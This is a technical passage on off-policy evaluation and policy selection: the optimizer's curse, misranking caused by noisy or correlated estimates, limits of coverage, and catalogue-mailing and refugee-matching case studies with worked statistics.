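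The researchers also estimated each placement's value using models refitted to 250 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws from the training data. The false gain shrank but remained large with boosted trees, and it was at least as large as before with a penalised logistic regression. It almost disappeared with a type of random forest designed to reduce bias, though not in every version of the simulation.

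The simulation is strong evidence against estimating a policy's value with the model used to design it, and against treating stability under resampling as confirmation. It is weaker evidence against using separate data for design and evaluation, which it didn't test. Bootstrap samples reuse the records that the design model learned from, so they repeat some of its sampling noise. An independent sample would probably have removed more of the false gain from the boosted trees, but not the part due to their constraints.

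Importance weighting on the 1,000 test refugees was right on average in the same simulation, but too noisy to be useful. If the 43 locations had been equally large, only about 23 of those refugees would have gone, by chance, to the location the new policy recommended. Bastani and colleagues think the curse is most dangerous with this intermediate amount of data, which is enough to make a model look accurate but too little to check its predictions without relying on a model.

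### Replies

Bastani and colleagues claim only that the published method would have reported a gain whether or not refugee matching works. They sent their criticism to the matching researchers, who reanalysed the real records in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). That paper compares the model-based gains with importance-weighted and doubly robust estimates, which both rely on the fact that the agency's past assignments were close to random. The table gives gains in the employment rate in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The observed rate was about 34 per cent.

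| Data | Model-based | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Updated | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Updated, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

Every point estimate is positive, and the model-based figure isn't consistently the highest. Counting other variants, the paper reports 30 such intervals, 23 of which lie clearly above zero. They reuse much of the same data, so they aren't 30 separate confirmations, but together they make it unlikely that the real gain is zero. They are much weaker evidence on whether the model overestimates the gain. On the original data, the doubly robust estimate is 3.6 points below the model's, which would mean that more than a quarter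 of the predicted gain was not real. But the interval is wide enough to allow for no overestimate or a much larger one. A trial would give a clearer answer, and Stanford HAI reports that Switzerland has been running a large randomised one since 2020.

Bansak and colleagues also explain why regularisation might have made their models too cautious. Their models pull predictions towards the average, so if some refugees do fare better in particular places, the models will understate those differences, and the true gain from matching can exceed the prediction. In the ridge example, however, the penalty created a difference between locations where none existed. Regularisation can therefore bias the estimate downwards by shrinking real differences or upwards by creating false ones, so an analyst can't assume that it makes the estimate conservative.

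Other researchers have tried to correct the optimism without setting data aside. Some work out how high an estimate should be, given that it was selected. Others calculate how errors in the model affect the optimiser's choice and subtract the resulting optimism. According to Bastani and colleagues, these corrections all assume in some form that the underlying estimates are unbiased. That is reasonable when a firm compares a few versions of a web page by showing each to a random group, because a group's average is an unbiased estimate, but not when a regularised model predicts a separate outcome for every person and action.

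Even a perfect correction doesn't change the policy. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the same three researchers had therefore proposed changing how the policy is chosen. They still hold out a test sample and value the policy on it by importance weighting, so a biased model can't inflate the result. But they design the policy with that test in mind, considering each candidate's expected improvement over the behaviour policy and its expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of its estimate.

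A policy that departs sharply from past practice matches few of the logged actions, so its estimated value has a large standard error and even a real improvement may go undetected. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the behaviour policy and changes the probabilities of actions most where the expected benefit is large and outcomes vary little. Any policy with a larger expected improvement has a lower expected z-score, so the firm has to decide how much expected improvement to give up for a better chance of showing that the new policy beats past practice. The firm still makes this choice using a model fitted to the training data, so a poor model can lead to a disappointing policy, but the held-out test can then reveal that the policy falls short.

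## When do point estimates put policies in the wrong order?

Held-out data can give an unbiased estimate of one policy's value, but a firm with several candidates also needs to know which is best. Point estimates put two policies in the wrong order when their errors favour the worse policy by more than the true gap in value. A model can therefore be badly wrong and still rank policies correctly, if it overestimates or underestimates all their values by similar amounts. If some estimates are much noisier than others, the ranking can be poor even when each estimate is right on average.

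### Unequal precision

Suppose policy A is worth 10 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.2, while policy B is worth 9 and its estimate has a standard error of 3. Both estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 3.01, and B looks better 37 per cent of the time. In general, if A is the better policy, the probability of misranking is

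P( V̂(B) > V̂(A) ) = Φ( −[V(A) − V(B)] / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of V̂(A) − V̂(B). Nearly all the noise here comes from B, so learning A's value exactly would still leave the probability at 37 per cent.

With 20 independent policies like B, the highest of their estimates averages about 14.6, and A looks best in only about one log in 8,000. The firm almost always adopts a policy worth 9 and expects about 14.6 from it, even though A is better and precisely estimated. Standard planning algorithms can make the same mistake because, as Mannor and colleagues point out, their policy-improvement step compares point estimates and ignores the variance around them.

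When two policies are nearly equal in value, the firm can easily misrank them but loses little by doing so. The expected loss is the gap in value multiplied by the probability of misranking, and for two policies with normal errors it never exceeds 0.17σ. With many noisy candidates, however, the expected loss can approach the whole gap, as it does with 20 policies like B.

One remedy is to pull each estimate towards a typical value before comparing policies, with noisier estimates pulled further. Suppose the firm believes that policies of this kind are worth 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then turns a noisy estimate of 14.6 into 9.56 and A's estimate of 10 into 9.96, so A ranks first again. But if the firm assumes a standard deviation of 3, the noisy estimate becomes 11.8 and A ranks below it. Choosing by a lower confidence bound also penalises noisy estimates, and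 it doesn't require such a prior.

### Errors that two policies share

The errors of A and B were independent by assumption. Policies valued in the same estimated model usually have correlated errors, because they all depend on the same P̂ and r̂. For two policies π and μ,

Var( V̂(π) − V̂(μ) ) = Var V̂(π) + Var V̂(μ) − 2 Cov( V̂(π), V̂(μ) )

If both standard errors are 3 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 1.34, compared with 4.24 for independent errors. With a true gap of 1, the probability of misranking falls from 41 to 23 per cent. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) shows that the difference between V̂(π) and V̂(μ) is more precise than V̂(π) alone exactly when the variance of V̂(μ) is less than twice their covariance. If the standard errors are equal, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Correlation helps much less when one estimate is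 much more precise than the other. For A and B, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the probability of misranking only from 37 to 36 per cent, because A has so little error to cancel against B's.

The covariance follows from the same first-order argument as the variance of a single policy's value. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The error in the policy's value is approximately the sum, over all state-action pairs, of x(s, a) times the error in the logged average of r + γV(s′). Records for different pairs are independent, so for two policies

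Var( V̂(π) − V̂(μ) ) ≈ Σₛ,ₐ [1 / N(s, a)] Var[ x_π(s, a)(r + γV_π(s′)) − x_μ(s, a)(r + γV_μ(s′)) | s, a ]

where the subscripts show which policy the visits and values belong to. A pair that only one policy uses contributes all its noise to the difference. A pair that both use contributes noise only if the policies visit it at different rates or value the next states differently.

In the two-state catalogue example, the estimated value for an active customer is $30 if the firm mails everyone and $24.65 if it mails only active customers. The standard errors of these estimates are about $8.80 and $9.30, counting only errors in the transition probabilities and treating the estimated probabilities as true. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the $5.35 difference would be $12.80, but the formula gives $6.90.

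The improvement comes from the row for mailing active customers, which both rules use. If the firm mails everyone, customers spend more time active (6.7 discounted visits instead of 5.1), but each lapse costs the firm less ($10 of future value instead of $13). These effects nearly cancel, so an error in that row shifts both values by almost the same amount. The remaining noise comes from the two rows for lapsed customers, each of which only one rule uses. If the firm logged thousands more mailings to active customers, both values would become more precise, but the firm would learn almost nothing about which rule is better.

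Operations researchers have used the same cancellation to compare designs for factories and queues. They simulate every design with the same estimated inputs, such as arrival rates. *Data-driven Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (2017) mentions a procedure that uses this "common input distribution effect" to build confidence intervals for all designs at once.

A transition that two policies share can still affect which one is better. In *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) construct a problem in which two policies take the same first action and differ only in two states that the process rarely reaches. Each policy acts well in a different one of these states, so which policy is better depends on which state is more likely, and that depends on a transition both policies share.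 They prove that the amount of data needed to choose reliably grows without limit as these states become rarer, even though learning the difference in rewards does not become harder.

Their positive result is that estimating only the differences between policies is almost enough to compare them. Once an analyst learns how a single reference policy behaves, they only need to learn how each candidate departs from it. Their algorithm collects new data, but the idea suggests using the behaviour policy as the reference in an offline comparison, since the log already records which states that policy reaches.

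### Overlapping intervals are not a tie

Analysts often draw a confidence interval around each estimate and conclude that two policies are tied if the intervals overlap. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* describes the same habit among biologists. Overlapping intervals don't show that two policies are tied, even when the errors are independent. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives the example of two overlapping 95 per cent intervals, from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84. The estimates are 3 and 12, with standard errors of 1 and 4, so their difference is 9, with a standard error of 4.12. If the true values were equal, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only 3 per cent of the time.

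Treating overlapping intervals as evidence that two policies don't differ is even more misleading when the estimates' errors are positively correlated. Suppose two policies have estimates of 30 and 27, each with a standard error of 3, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Their 95% intervals, 24.1 to 35.9 and 21.1 to 32.9, overlap for most of their length. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 5.6, which excludes zero. A common rule of thumb is that two estimates don't differ significantly if one lies inside the other's interval. This is true for independent estimates, but it fails here because the errors are correlated.

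Jeunen and Ustimenko used importance weighting to estimate the values of pairs of policies in simulated recommendation problems. They detected real differences more often when they computed an interval for the difference between two policies' values than when they checked whether the policies' separate intervals overlapped.

They also tested two trained policies on a short-video platform, each against the existing policy for 14 days. The target metric rose by between 0.04 and 0.27 per cent with a policy trained on its own estimated value, and by between 0.14 and 0.32 per cent with one trained on its estimated advantage over the existing policy. Here too, the overlap between the intervals isn't enough to tell whether the policies differ. If the tests were independent, the interval for the second policy's gain minus the first's runs from about −0.07 to 0.22 percentage points, so the experiment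 doesn't establish which training method is better.

Another approach is to estimate each policy's probability of being the best across the models that the data allow. Song and Kim (2025), in *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection*, start from a Bayesian distribution over a simulator's unknown parameters. For each candidate, they add up the probability of the parameter values that would make it the best. They then choose the candidate with the highest total, which they call the most probable best. Errors shared by the candidates need no separate correction, because all candidates are compared under the same parameter values.

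Song and Kim prove that the probability attached to the chosen candidate approaches one exponentially fast as real-world data accumulate. The rate depends on how far the true parameters are from the nearest ones that would make another candidate best. In the catalogue example, the true return rate is 0.15, and mailing lapsed customers pays only if the return rate is above about 0.16. Even if everything else were known, the firm would need around 1,300 logged mailings to bring the standard error of the estimated return rate down to that gap of about 0.01, and running the simulator for longer would not reduce this error.

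With little data, however, choosing the policy most likely to be the best can favour policies with imprecise estimates. Suppose A's estimate is 10 and 20 independent policies each have an estimate of 9, with the same standard errors as before. If the firm has no prior reason to favour any value, each of the 20 noisy policies has about a 5 per cent chance of being the best, while A's chance is about one in 8,000. The rule would therefore reject A, although A has the highest expected value.

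### A reversal in the catalogue data

In the examples so far, the estimates were unbiased before anyone chose between them. But if each candidate policy was produced by optimisation, its estimate is already inflated, and the inflation can differ between candidates. Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, found a clear case in the records of the women's clothing firm. They sorted active customers into 500 states using 13 measures of past purchases, past mailings and the season. They designed one mailing policy from the records of 1.64 million customers and another from a random 100,000 of them.

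The table gives each policy's value in the model used to design it, and then its value after correction on data from another 100,000 customers that neither design used.

| Monthly interest rate | 1.64 million customers, apparent | 100,000 customers, apparent | 1.64 million customers, corrected | 100,000 customers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $12.36 | $13.20 | $11.88 | $11.57 |
| 10% | $19.57 | $20.90 | $18.82 | $18.18 |
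| 5% | $42.40 | $44.90 | $40.40 | $38.76 |
| 3% | $74.14 | $78.31 | $71.16 | $67.76 |
| 0.87% | $260.03 | $275.45 | $248.81 | $235.07 |

The policy designed on less data looked better at every interest rate but was worse at every rate after correction. At 3 per cent, the rate the firm recommended, its apparent lead of $4.17 became a deficit of $3.40. The corrected values have standard errors of $0.51 and $0.47, so the deficit is almost five standard errors even if the errors are independent. The researchers valued both policies on the same held-out customers, so the errors are probably positively correlated, which would make the deficit more certain.

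The difference in sample size explains this reversal. The larger sample averaged about 82,000 records per state-action pair, and the smaller one about 4,700. Estimates from the smaller sample therefore had larger errors for the optimiser to exploit, and the correction removed $10.55 from the value of the policy built on it, but only $2.98 from the other policy's value. A firm that repeated the exercise with fresh samples should expect the same pattern. If it compares policies by the values reported when each was designed, it will tend to favour those built on the least data.

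Both policies still appeared better than the firm's existing one, whose corrected value was $55.25. Picking the wrong policy would have cost the firm about a fifth of the available improvement. The two policies' corrected values may still include errors from the choice of states, because the same states were used to design and evaluate the policies.

A fair comparison therefore requires valuing every candidate on the same held-out records. Li draws a similar lesson from the benchmark of rules that treat a fixed share of people. In its main experiments, each candidate rule had its own log, in which past decisions followed that candidate's scores. Li warns that ranking these estimates compares pairs of policies and logs, so a policy may come first only because its log was more informative.

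### How a wrong model can rank policies correctly

The simulation identity shows when shared errors cancel exactly. Write b(s, a) for the one-step error in that identity when the policy takes action a in state s. Ariq and Ahmad apply the identity to each of two policies and subtract:

[V(π) − V(μ)] − [V̂(π) − V̂(μ)] = [ average of b under π − average of b under μ ] / (1 − γ)

Each average is taken over the policy's own occupancy, and the one-step errors are computed with that policy's estimated values. If γ = 0.99 and the model understates every reward by 0.5, each policy's estimated value is 50 too low, but the estimated differences between policies are exact.

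An error in estimated rewards is sure to leave the ranking of policies unchanged only if it is the same in every state the policies reach, including after the process has effectively ended. Suppose a publisher's model overstates each monthly payment by ten cents but correctly predicts no payments from subscribers who have left. A policy that keeps subscribers for ten discounted months is then overvalued by $1 per subscriber, and one that keeps them for twenty is overvalued by $2. Although the error is the same for every payment, it adds more to the estimated value of policies with better retention.

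Ariq and Ahmad also bound the error when cancellation is only partial. Let c(s, a) be an error common to both policies, let R be the difference between its largest and smallest values, and let e be the most by which either policy's one-step error departs from c. Let D be the share of discounted time that would have to move to a different state or action to make the two occupancies equal. The error in the difference is then at most

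(2e + RD) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, e = 0.001, R = 0.2 and D = 0.05, the estimated difference between the two policies' values is off by at most 1.2, even if the common error puts both values 50 too low. The bound suggests that a model should compare similar policies well but do worse when one policy has learned to visit states where the model's errors raise that policy's estimated value.

The size of the common error also matters for guarantees about selection. *Top-one regret* is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the one selected. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a paper on evaluating advertising systems, bounds it by splitting it into three parts:

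regret = [V(best) − V̂(best)] + [V̂(best) − V̂(selected)] + [V̂(selected) − V(selected)]

The middle part can't be positive, because the selected policy has the highest estimate. The other two are estimation errors, so the regret is at most twice the largest error in any candidate's estimated value. If every estimate is exactly 50 too low, this bound is 100. Ariq and Ahmad's version uses only the error in the estimated difference between the best and the selected policy, and correctly gives a regret of zero. An analyst seldom knows either error, but a model can rank policies correctly despite poor absolute accuracy, so poor accuracy alone isn't enough reason to reject it for ranking.

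### How large can a reversal be?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it puts some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true process. The paper proves that a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true process does. The proof assumes that an analyst can choose any action probabilities, and that both the model and the true process give different policies different values.

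The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If the direction that most improves the policy in the model differs at all from the direction that most improves it in reality, some small change raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality. The model's estimates then put the policies before and after that change in the wrong order. If the two directions agree for every policy, the rankings are identical. The result holds even among nearly optimal policies. For a finite list of candidates, reversals are not inevitable, but the paper leaves open what conditions would let an imperfect model avoid them.

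The theorem counts reversals of any size, including ones too small to matter. If policy π is better than another policy by more than g in reality but worse by more than g in the model, the model has shifted the difference between their values by more than 2g, so at least one of the two values is off by more than g. Lobel and Parr's bound on the value error therefore limits g. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a total row error of 0.01, g can't exceed 0.43 at γ = 0.9, but it could be as large as 33.1 at γ = 0.99.

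*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this limit is tight and derives a "safe horizon" from it. With the same row error, 1/(1 − γ) must be at most about 15 steps to rule out reversals larger than one unit of reward. Like other worst-case results, this one predicts typical errors poorly, and if the firm shortens the horizon to satisfy it, the resulting ranking may answer a different problem from the one the firm faces.

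### Rank correlation and the top choice

Researchers often summarise how well a model ranks policies with a rank correlation. Kendall's version, written τ, takes every pair of policies and counts how many the model puts in the right order:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for a complete reversal. Unlike top-one regret, it gives every pair of policies the same weight, regardless of where they rank or how much their values differ.

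Suppose a model ranks 45 policies perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Of the 990 pairs, only the 44 that include the misplaced policy are in the wrong order. The rank correlation is (946 − 44)/990 = 0.91, which most researchers would call excellent, but a firm that adopts the top-ranked policy gets the worst of the 45. If a model instead puts the best policy first and orders the rest at random, the rank correlation is only about 0.04 on average, but adopting the top-ranked policy leads to no regret.

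This kind of failure is realistic because selecting the policy with the best estimated value favours policies whose estimates have favourable errors. An unusually favourable error in one policy's value barely affects a correlation over all pairs, but it can change which policy ranks first.

### A test with 45 policies

In November 2026, Ariq and Ahmad reported a direct test of these ideas on two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking two-legged figure. Their preprint is small, with one set of policies and one learned model per task, so its results are best read as examples. For each task, they trained policies with three algorithms, three times each, and saved five versions from every run, which gave 45 policies. They fitted an ensemble of five neural networks to 500,000 recorded transitions and ran each policy in this learned model 128 times, for 500 steps each time. They used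 50 runs of each policy in the actual simulator as the reference for its true value.

| | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | 0.962 | 0.800 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, out of 990 (approximate) | 19 | 99 |
| Normalised top-one regret, 8 candidates | 0.0011 | 0.047 |
| Normalised top-one regret, 32 candidates | 0.0001 | 0.083 |

The researchers drew 200 random pools of candidates at each size and selected the policy with the highest model value from each pool. On the cheetah task, the selected policy was almost always close to the best. On the walker task, regret rose by 75 per cent as the pool grew from 8 to 32 policies, despite a rank correlation of 0.800. The optimizer's curse would predict such a rise. The pools overlapped heavily, so the increase may be specific to these 45 policies.

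Shared errors cancelled much more on the walker task than on the cheetah task. For two policy versions from the same training run, the error in the estimated difference between them was 11 per cent of a baseline built from their separate errors on the walker task, and 67 per cent on the cheetah task. Related policies were also easier to rank on the walker task, where the model reversed 4.4 per cent of pairs from the same run and 19.1 per cent of pairs from runs with different random seeds. On the cheetah task, however, errors cancelled slightly less within runs than between them, so the similarity of two policies does not reliably predict how well a model will compare them.

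Ariq and Ahmad then took ten policies from each task and trained them further inside the fixed model. True returns fell by an average of 22.4 on the cheetah task and 28.5 on the walker task, and the model reversed the order of the old and new versions in 30 and 20 per cent of cases. The average return in the model also fell, by 4.6 and 17.5, so the training did not, on average, find policies that looked better but were worse. More often, the model failed to capture much of the decline. One cheetah policy's true return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while its return in the model rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9.

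Finally, they tested whether a few real runs could correct the ranking. Their method adds the average error observed in real runs to the model's estimate of the difference between two policies. They started both policies from the same initial conditions, hoping that the errors in individual runs would be correlated and make the correction more precise. The correlations were only 0.007 and 0.090, and matching the starting conditions changed the standard deviation of the difference by less than 3 per cent on either task. The policies soon moved into different situations, where the model's errors were different. The model's average errors can therefore cancel between two policies even when its errors in individual runs don't.

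The real runs still improved selection on the walker task. Using 16 runs reduced the average normalised regret from 0.069 to 0.032, and using 64 reduced it to 0.018. But with 64 runs, a method that did not use the model and progressively dropped the worst performers did better, with a regret of 0.012. On the cheetah task, where the model's ranking was already nearly perfect, corrections based on 16 runs made selection slightly worse because they added more noise than the error they removed.

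Ariq and Ahmad's confidence intervals were usually too wide to certify a winner. With 64 runs, the researchers could certify one in 13.2 per cent of selections on the cheetah task and in none on the walker task. The intervals contained the true differences more than 99 per cent of the time, well above the required 93 per cent. Narrower intervals could have allowed more certifications, but on the walker task the candidate that the model ranked first was often not the best.

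## What happens when the log rarely shows the actions a policy would take?

The comparisons so far have assumed that the log contains records of every action under consideration. If an action has few records, the estimate becomes noisier, and its standard error usually increases accordingly. If an action has no records, the log doesn't contain enough information to determine the policy's value, yet the standard error may be zero.

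### Coverage and the occupancy ratio

Coverage is the degree to which the log contains the states and actions the target policy would visit. The occupancy ratio, d(s, a)/b(s, a), measures coverage for each state-action pair. Here d(s, a) is the policy's occupancy, the share of discounted time it spends taking action a in state s, and b(s, a) = N(s, a)/n is the share of the log's n records that show that pair.

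In the two-state catalogue example, each state-action pair makes up a quarter of the log. Under the estimated model, a customer who starts active and always receives the catalogue is active for 67 per cent of discounted time and lapsed for 33 per cent. The ratios for the two "mail" rows are therefore 2.69 and 1.31, and the ratios for the two "skip" rows are zero.

Writing the first-order variance of the estimated value in terms of d and b shows what the ratio does:

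Var V̂ ≈ [1 / (n(1 − γ)²)] Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) · [d(s, a)/b(s, a)] · Var[ reward + γV(s′) | s, a ]

The ratio multiplies each pair's contribution to the variance. If a pair's share of the log halves, its contribution doubles.

*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest ratio over all state-action pairs as the simplest summary of coverage. It can't be less than 1, because d and b both sum to 1. The paper also describes a less demanding measure for values that are linear in a set of features. When every pair has its own feature, this measure equals the average ratio weighted by d, which is 2.24 in the example. A pair with a ratio of 100 adds only 0.1 to this average if the policy spends a thousandth of its time there.

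The same log can cover one policy well and another badly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions whose average rewards are 1 and 0, with noise of standard deviation 1. The log contains the better action n − 1 times and the worse one once. The ratio is barely above 1 for always taking the better action and n for always taking the worse one. When n is large, an analyst who picks the action with the higher average reward in the log will choose the worse one about 16 per cent of the time, and further records of the better action won't reduce that figure.

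### Two environments that produce the same log

Suppose the behaviour policy never takes action a in state s. Consider two environments that differ only in what follows that action there. Both produce any given log with the same probability, so every estimator has the same distribution of results in both. If the target policy is worth V₁ in one environment and V₂ in the other, then

|V̂ − V₁| + |V̂ − V₂| ≥ |V₁ − V₂|

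so in at least one of them the average error is at least half the gap between the two values. The size of the log doesn't appear in the argument, so collecting more data under the same behaviour policy can't help.

For example, suppose the catalogue firm has never mailed a lapsed customer and wants to value a policy of mailing everyone. Even if it knows everything about active customers, the Bellman equation for the active state gives only

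V(active) = 17.14 + 0.643 V(lapsed)

The log determines the two numbers but not V(lapsed). Suppose each mailing to a lapsed customer loses 70 cents on average. An active customer is then worth $12.64 if lapsed customers never return and $39.61 if they all return by the next mailing date. Any single estimate is off by at least $13.48 in one of these cases.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, similarly split the value of a policy for one-step decisions, estimating the part that comes from logged actions and putting upper and lower bounds on the rest. If a policy takes unlogged actions for 10 per cent of people and outcomes lie between 0 and 100, the range is 10 points wide. It narrows if the analyst assumes that similar people respond similarly, and repeating the calculation with stronger and weaker versions of that assumption shows how much the answer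 depends on it. If the catalogue firm were sure that between 10 and 30 per cent of mailed lapsed customers would return, its range would shrink to between $21.24 and $30, though it could not confirm those limits from its own log.

*DOLCE* (2025) describes another approach, which is to change the target policy so that it takes only actions in the log. This makes it possible to estimate the value, but it is the value of a different policy.

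Mannor and colleagues assume that the log contains every state-action pair. They consider this assumption fairly weak because past policies usually varied through experiments, mistakes and changes of strategy. But one record of a pair is enough to satisfy it, and the corresponding row of P̂ then gives the recorded outcome a probability of 1, with an estimated variance of zero.

### Events that never appear in the log

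A log can contain many trials of an action and still miss some of its possible outcomes. An outcome with probability 0.01 is absent from 100 independent trials with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The estimated model then gives that outcome zero probability and, as with the log of fifty renewals in the survival chain, zero variance. Mannor and colleagues assume that any transition missing from the log can't happen, and acknowledge that their bias formula doesn't account for possible transitions that are missing by chance.

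Suppose a factory can skip a machine's routine maintenance. Each skip saves $50 but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a breakdown that costs $10,000, after which workers repair the machine and it returns to work. Each skip therefore loses $50 on average. With γ = 0.99, always skipping is worth $5,000 less than always maintaining the machine. The log contains 100 skips.

| Breakdowns in the log | Probability | Estimated value of skipping | Standard error |
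|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | $5,000 | $0 |
| 1 | 37% | −$5,000 | $9,950 |
| 2 | 18% | −$15,000 | $14,000 |
| 3 | 6% | −$25,000 | $17,060 |

The estimate is right on average over all possible logs. But an optimiser would choose to skip exactly when the log shows no breakdowns, which is also when the standard error is zero. If a plant had ten such machines, each with its own log, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one log showed no breakdowns.

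A better limit is the highest probability at which the event would still have a reasonable chance of going unseen. Taking that chance to be 5 per cent gives (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 skips without a breakdown, the 95 per cent upper limit on the breakdown probability is therefore about 3 per cent. At that probability, skipping is worth −$25,000, although the estimate is $5,000.

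In general, an unseen event that costs L each time could lower a policy's value by as much as

x(s, a) · 3L / N(s, a)

where x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes the action. The factory would need 3,000 skips without a breakdown to bring this figure down to $1,000. The log can't supply L, so someone who knows the machine has to say what might go wrong and how much it would cost.

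Unseen transitions are common even in large logs. Simester and colleagues, in their study of the clothing catalogue, estimated a table of a million transition probabilities, covering two actions in each of 500 active states and 1,000 possible next states. In data from 1.64 million customers, 80 per cent of the entries had no recorded transition, mostly because the transition was impossible. In data from 100,000 of those customers, 90 per cent had none. The smaller sample therefore missed about half the transitions that appear in the larger one.

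Measures of coverage can miss the same events. For finding a good policy, theorists measure coverage by the largest occupancy ratio of the best policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can compute this coefficient exactly from data, because the best policy is unknown. Even for a given target policy, the occupancy d depends on the unknown transition probabilities. If an analyst computes d in an estimated model that wrongly treats a state as unreachable, the ratio there is zero and coverage looks adequate.

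### The mailing trial

Simester and colleagues tested their mailing policy in a field trial with 60,000 of the firm's customers, chosen at random from those who had bought something in the previous three years. The trial lasted six months and covered 12 mailing dates. The researchers divided the customers into three groups of about 20,000 by the estimated value of their starting state, with cut-offs at $24 and $71. Within each group, they randomly assigned customers to the new policy or the firm's existing one. Because time was short, they had to use the policy designed on a sample of 100,000 customers, which was the weaker of the two in the earlier comparison of sample sizes.

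The table gives the difference between the new policy and the existing one, as a percentage of the result under the existing one.

| | Low-value customers | Moderate-value customers | High-value customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month profit, predicted | −56 | −2 | 0 |
| Six-month profit, observed | −96 | 0 | −26 |
| Future value at the end, predicted | +22 | +7 | +5 |
| Future value at the end, observed | +27 | +14 | −15 |
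| Total profit, predicted | +11 | +5 | +3 |
| Total profit, observed | +7 | +10 | −16 |

Total profit is the six-month profit plus the future value of the customers at the end of the trial. The "observed" future value is itself a model estimate, because the researchers recorded which state each customer had reached and used the model's value for that state under the firm's existing policy. The trial therefore tested whether customers moved to the states the model predicted, but not whether those states were worth as much as it estimated.

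This matters most for the low-value group. The new policy mailed these customers more often, and almost all of their six-month profit disappeared. The 7 per cent gain depends entirely on future purchases that the trial didn't last long enough to observe. Six-month profit didn't rise in any group. The paper gives no standard errors for the differences, so the gap between a predicted 5 per cent and an observed 10 per cent may be due to chance.

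The result for high-value customers is easier to interpret, because much of the loss was in profit that the firm measured. The new policy mailed these customers much less often than the existing one did, and sales fell by more than the firm saved on mailing.

### Why the counts overstated the information

The firm had mailed its high-value customers so often that less than 15 per cent of their records showed what happened without a catalogue. In one state the share was only 7 per cent. Almost all of these records came from nine of the 108 mailing dates. Simester and colleagues concluded that the log contained too little data to predict reliably what would happen if the firm stopped mailing these customers.

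The number of records can hide this problem. Customers skipped on the same date share whatever was unusual about it, such as the weather, a holiday or an unpopular collection. Suppose N records are spread evenly over k dates, and such shared influences account for a fraction ρ of the variance in outcomes. The variance of the average outcome is then

σ² [ ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/N ]

where σ² is the variance of a single outcome. With 9,000 records, nine dates and ρ = 0.05, the average is only as precise as one from about 177 independent records. Even with unlimited customers on those nine dates, it could never be more precise than an average of 180 independent records. The count-based formulas would treat all 9,000 records as independent and give a standard error about seven times too small.

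Held-out data didn't expose the problem, because the researchers split the data by customer. The held-out customers had the same mailing dates, so an unusual date could distort both samples in the same direction. After the researchers used those customers to correct the value estimates, the policy still looked clearly better than the existing one. Holding out whole mailing dates would have been a better test, although there were only nine to divide.

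The trial policy also withheld catalogues repeatedly. In the log, a high-value customer who missed one catalogue usually received the next. The model therefore had to predict the effect of a long gap mainly by combining the effects of single skips. Its states included measures of recent mailings, but Simester and colleagues acknowledge that these may not capture every change in behaviour that a new policy causes. The trial can't separate the effect of this possible error from the effect of the data shortage.

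Low coverage doesn't always lead to such a failure. The firm had mailed some of its less valuable customers only 9 per cent of the time, yet the total for the low-value group was close to the prediction. The results for high-value customers improved during the trial. In the last four weeks, the firm sent them 20 per cent fewer catalogues under the new policy but earned over 2 per cent more gross profit before mailing costs. Those four weeks were picked out afterwards, so they are weak evidence that the policy would eventually have paid off. The firm was keen to adopt the new policy for less valuable customers but kept its existing policy for the most valuable ones.

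### Filling gaps with a fitted function

A regression or neural network can extrapolate from other states or actions to give an estimate for an action that the log never shows in some state. Such a model can be accurate for most of the log and badly wrong in regions with few records, as the straight line fitted to the dosing data was. Simester and colleagues warn that a new mailing policy can move customers into such a region.

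Extrapolation works when the assumed form is right. For example, economists sometimes model customers as making their own purchasing plans, which lets them predict responses to mailing policies that no firm has tried. But Khan and colleagues point out that the data can't show whether a model is accurate where there are no records. Its predictions there may look as certain as its other predictions.

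### How much data would be enough?

A lower bound answers this by giving a number of records below which no method can guarantee an accurate answer for every problem of a certain kind. When the analyst can list the states individually and the log never shows an action that the target policy needs, no number is enough. When the log does cover the relevant pairs, the requirement is manageable. Chen and colleagues show that finding a policy within ε of the best requires a number of records proportional to

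|S| C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

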